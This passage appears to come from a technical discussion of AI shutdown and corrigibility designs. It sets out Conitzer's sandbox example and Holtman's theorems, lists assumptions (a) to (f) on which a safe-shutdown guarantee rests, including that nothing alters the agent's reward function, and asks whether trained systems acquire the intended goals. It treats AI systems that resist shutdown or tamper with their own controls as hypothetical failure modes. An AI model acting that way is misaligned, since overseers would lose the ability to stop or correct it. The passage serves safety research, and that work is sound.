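If the four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous system. Suppose danger begins at level 10 and the inner sandbox holds systems below level 5. People try a system at level 7, it presses the button, and they stop. This example shows that the four assumptions can all hold at once. If people instead jump from level 4 to level 12, assumption (b) fails and the theorem no longer applies.

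The proof takes one sentence, because the assumptions contain nearly all the difficulty. Assumption (c), for example, simply states that the system behaves as intended. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents the exercise as a way to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. Holtman's theorems do more deductive work, since they derive the agent's behaviour from its reward function. But a reader has to collect many of their assumptions from the definitions. In Conitzer's format, the repaired version of S1 would assume that:

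- (a) the agent chooses from a finite set of actions;
- (b) its discount factor is below 1;
- (c) one finite bound covers the rewards of every payload the terminal accepts;
- (d) the agent always receives a correct copy of the previous signal;
- (e) it computes every value exactly, from one consistent set of forecasts, and breaks ties by a fixed rule;
- (f) nothing can alter the container reward function or the rest of the compute core.

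Designers can guarantee (a), (b) and (c) when they build the system. Holtman's learning agent has (d) built into its forecasts. A practical planner will not satisfy (e). Shielding and guards can make (f) more likely, but no design can guarantee it.

The list also assumes that people can give the agent the reward function they wrote. One commenter on the 2019 paper grouped it with what people at MIRI called "lonely engineer" approaches. The commenter thought these approaches were important but worried that they assume an extraordinary ability to choose an agent's utility function. Holtman's agents maximise the container function by definition, but if a system acquires its goals through training, somebody would first have to show that it does the same. Nayebi acknowledges a similar burden for the design with five utilities, where the remaining risk depends on how well the training data and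 evaluations cover the situations the system will meet.
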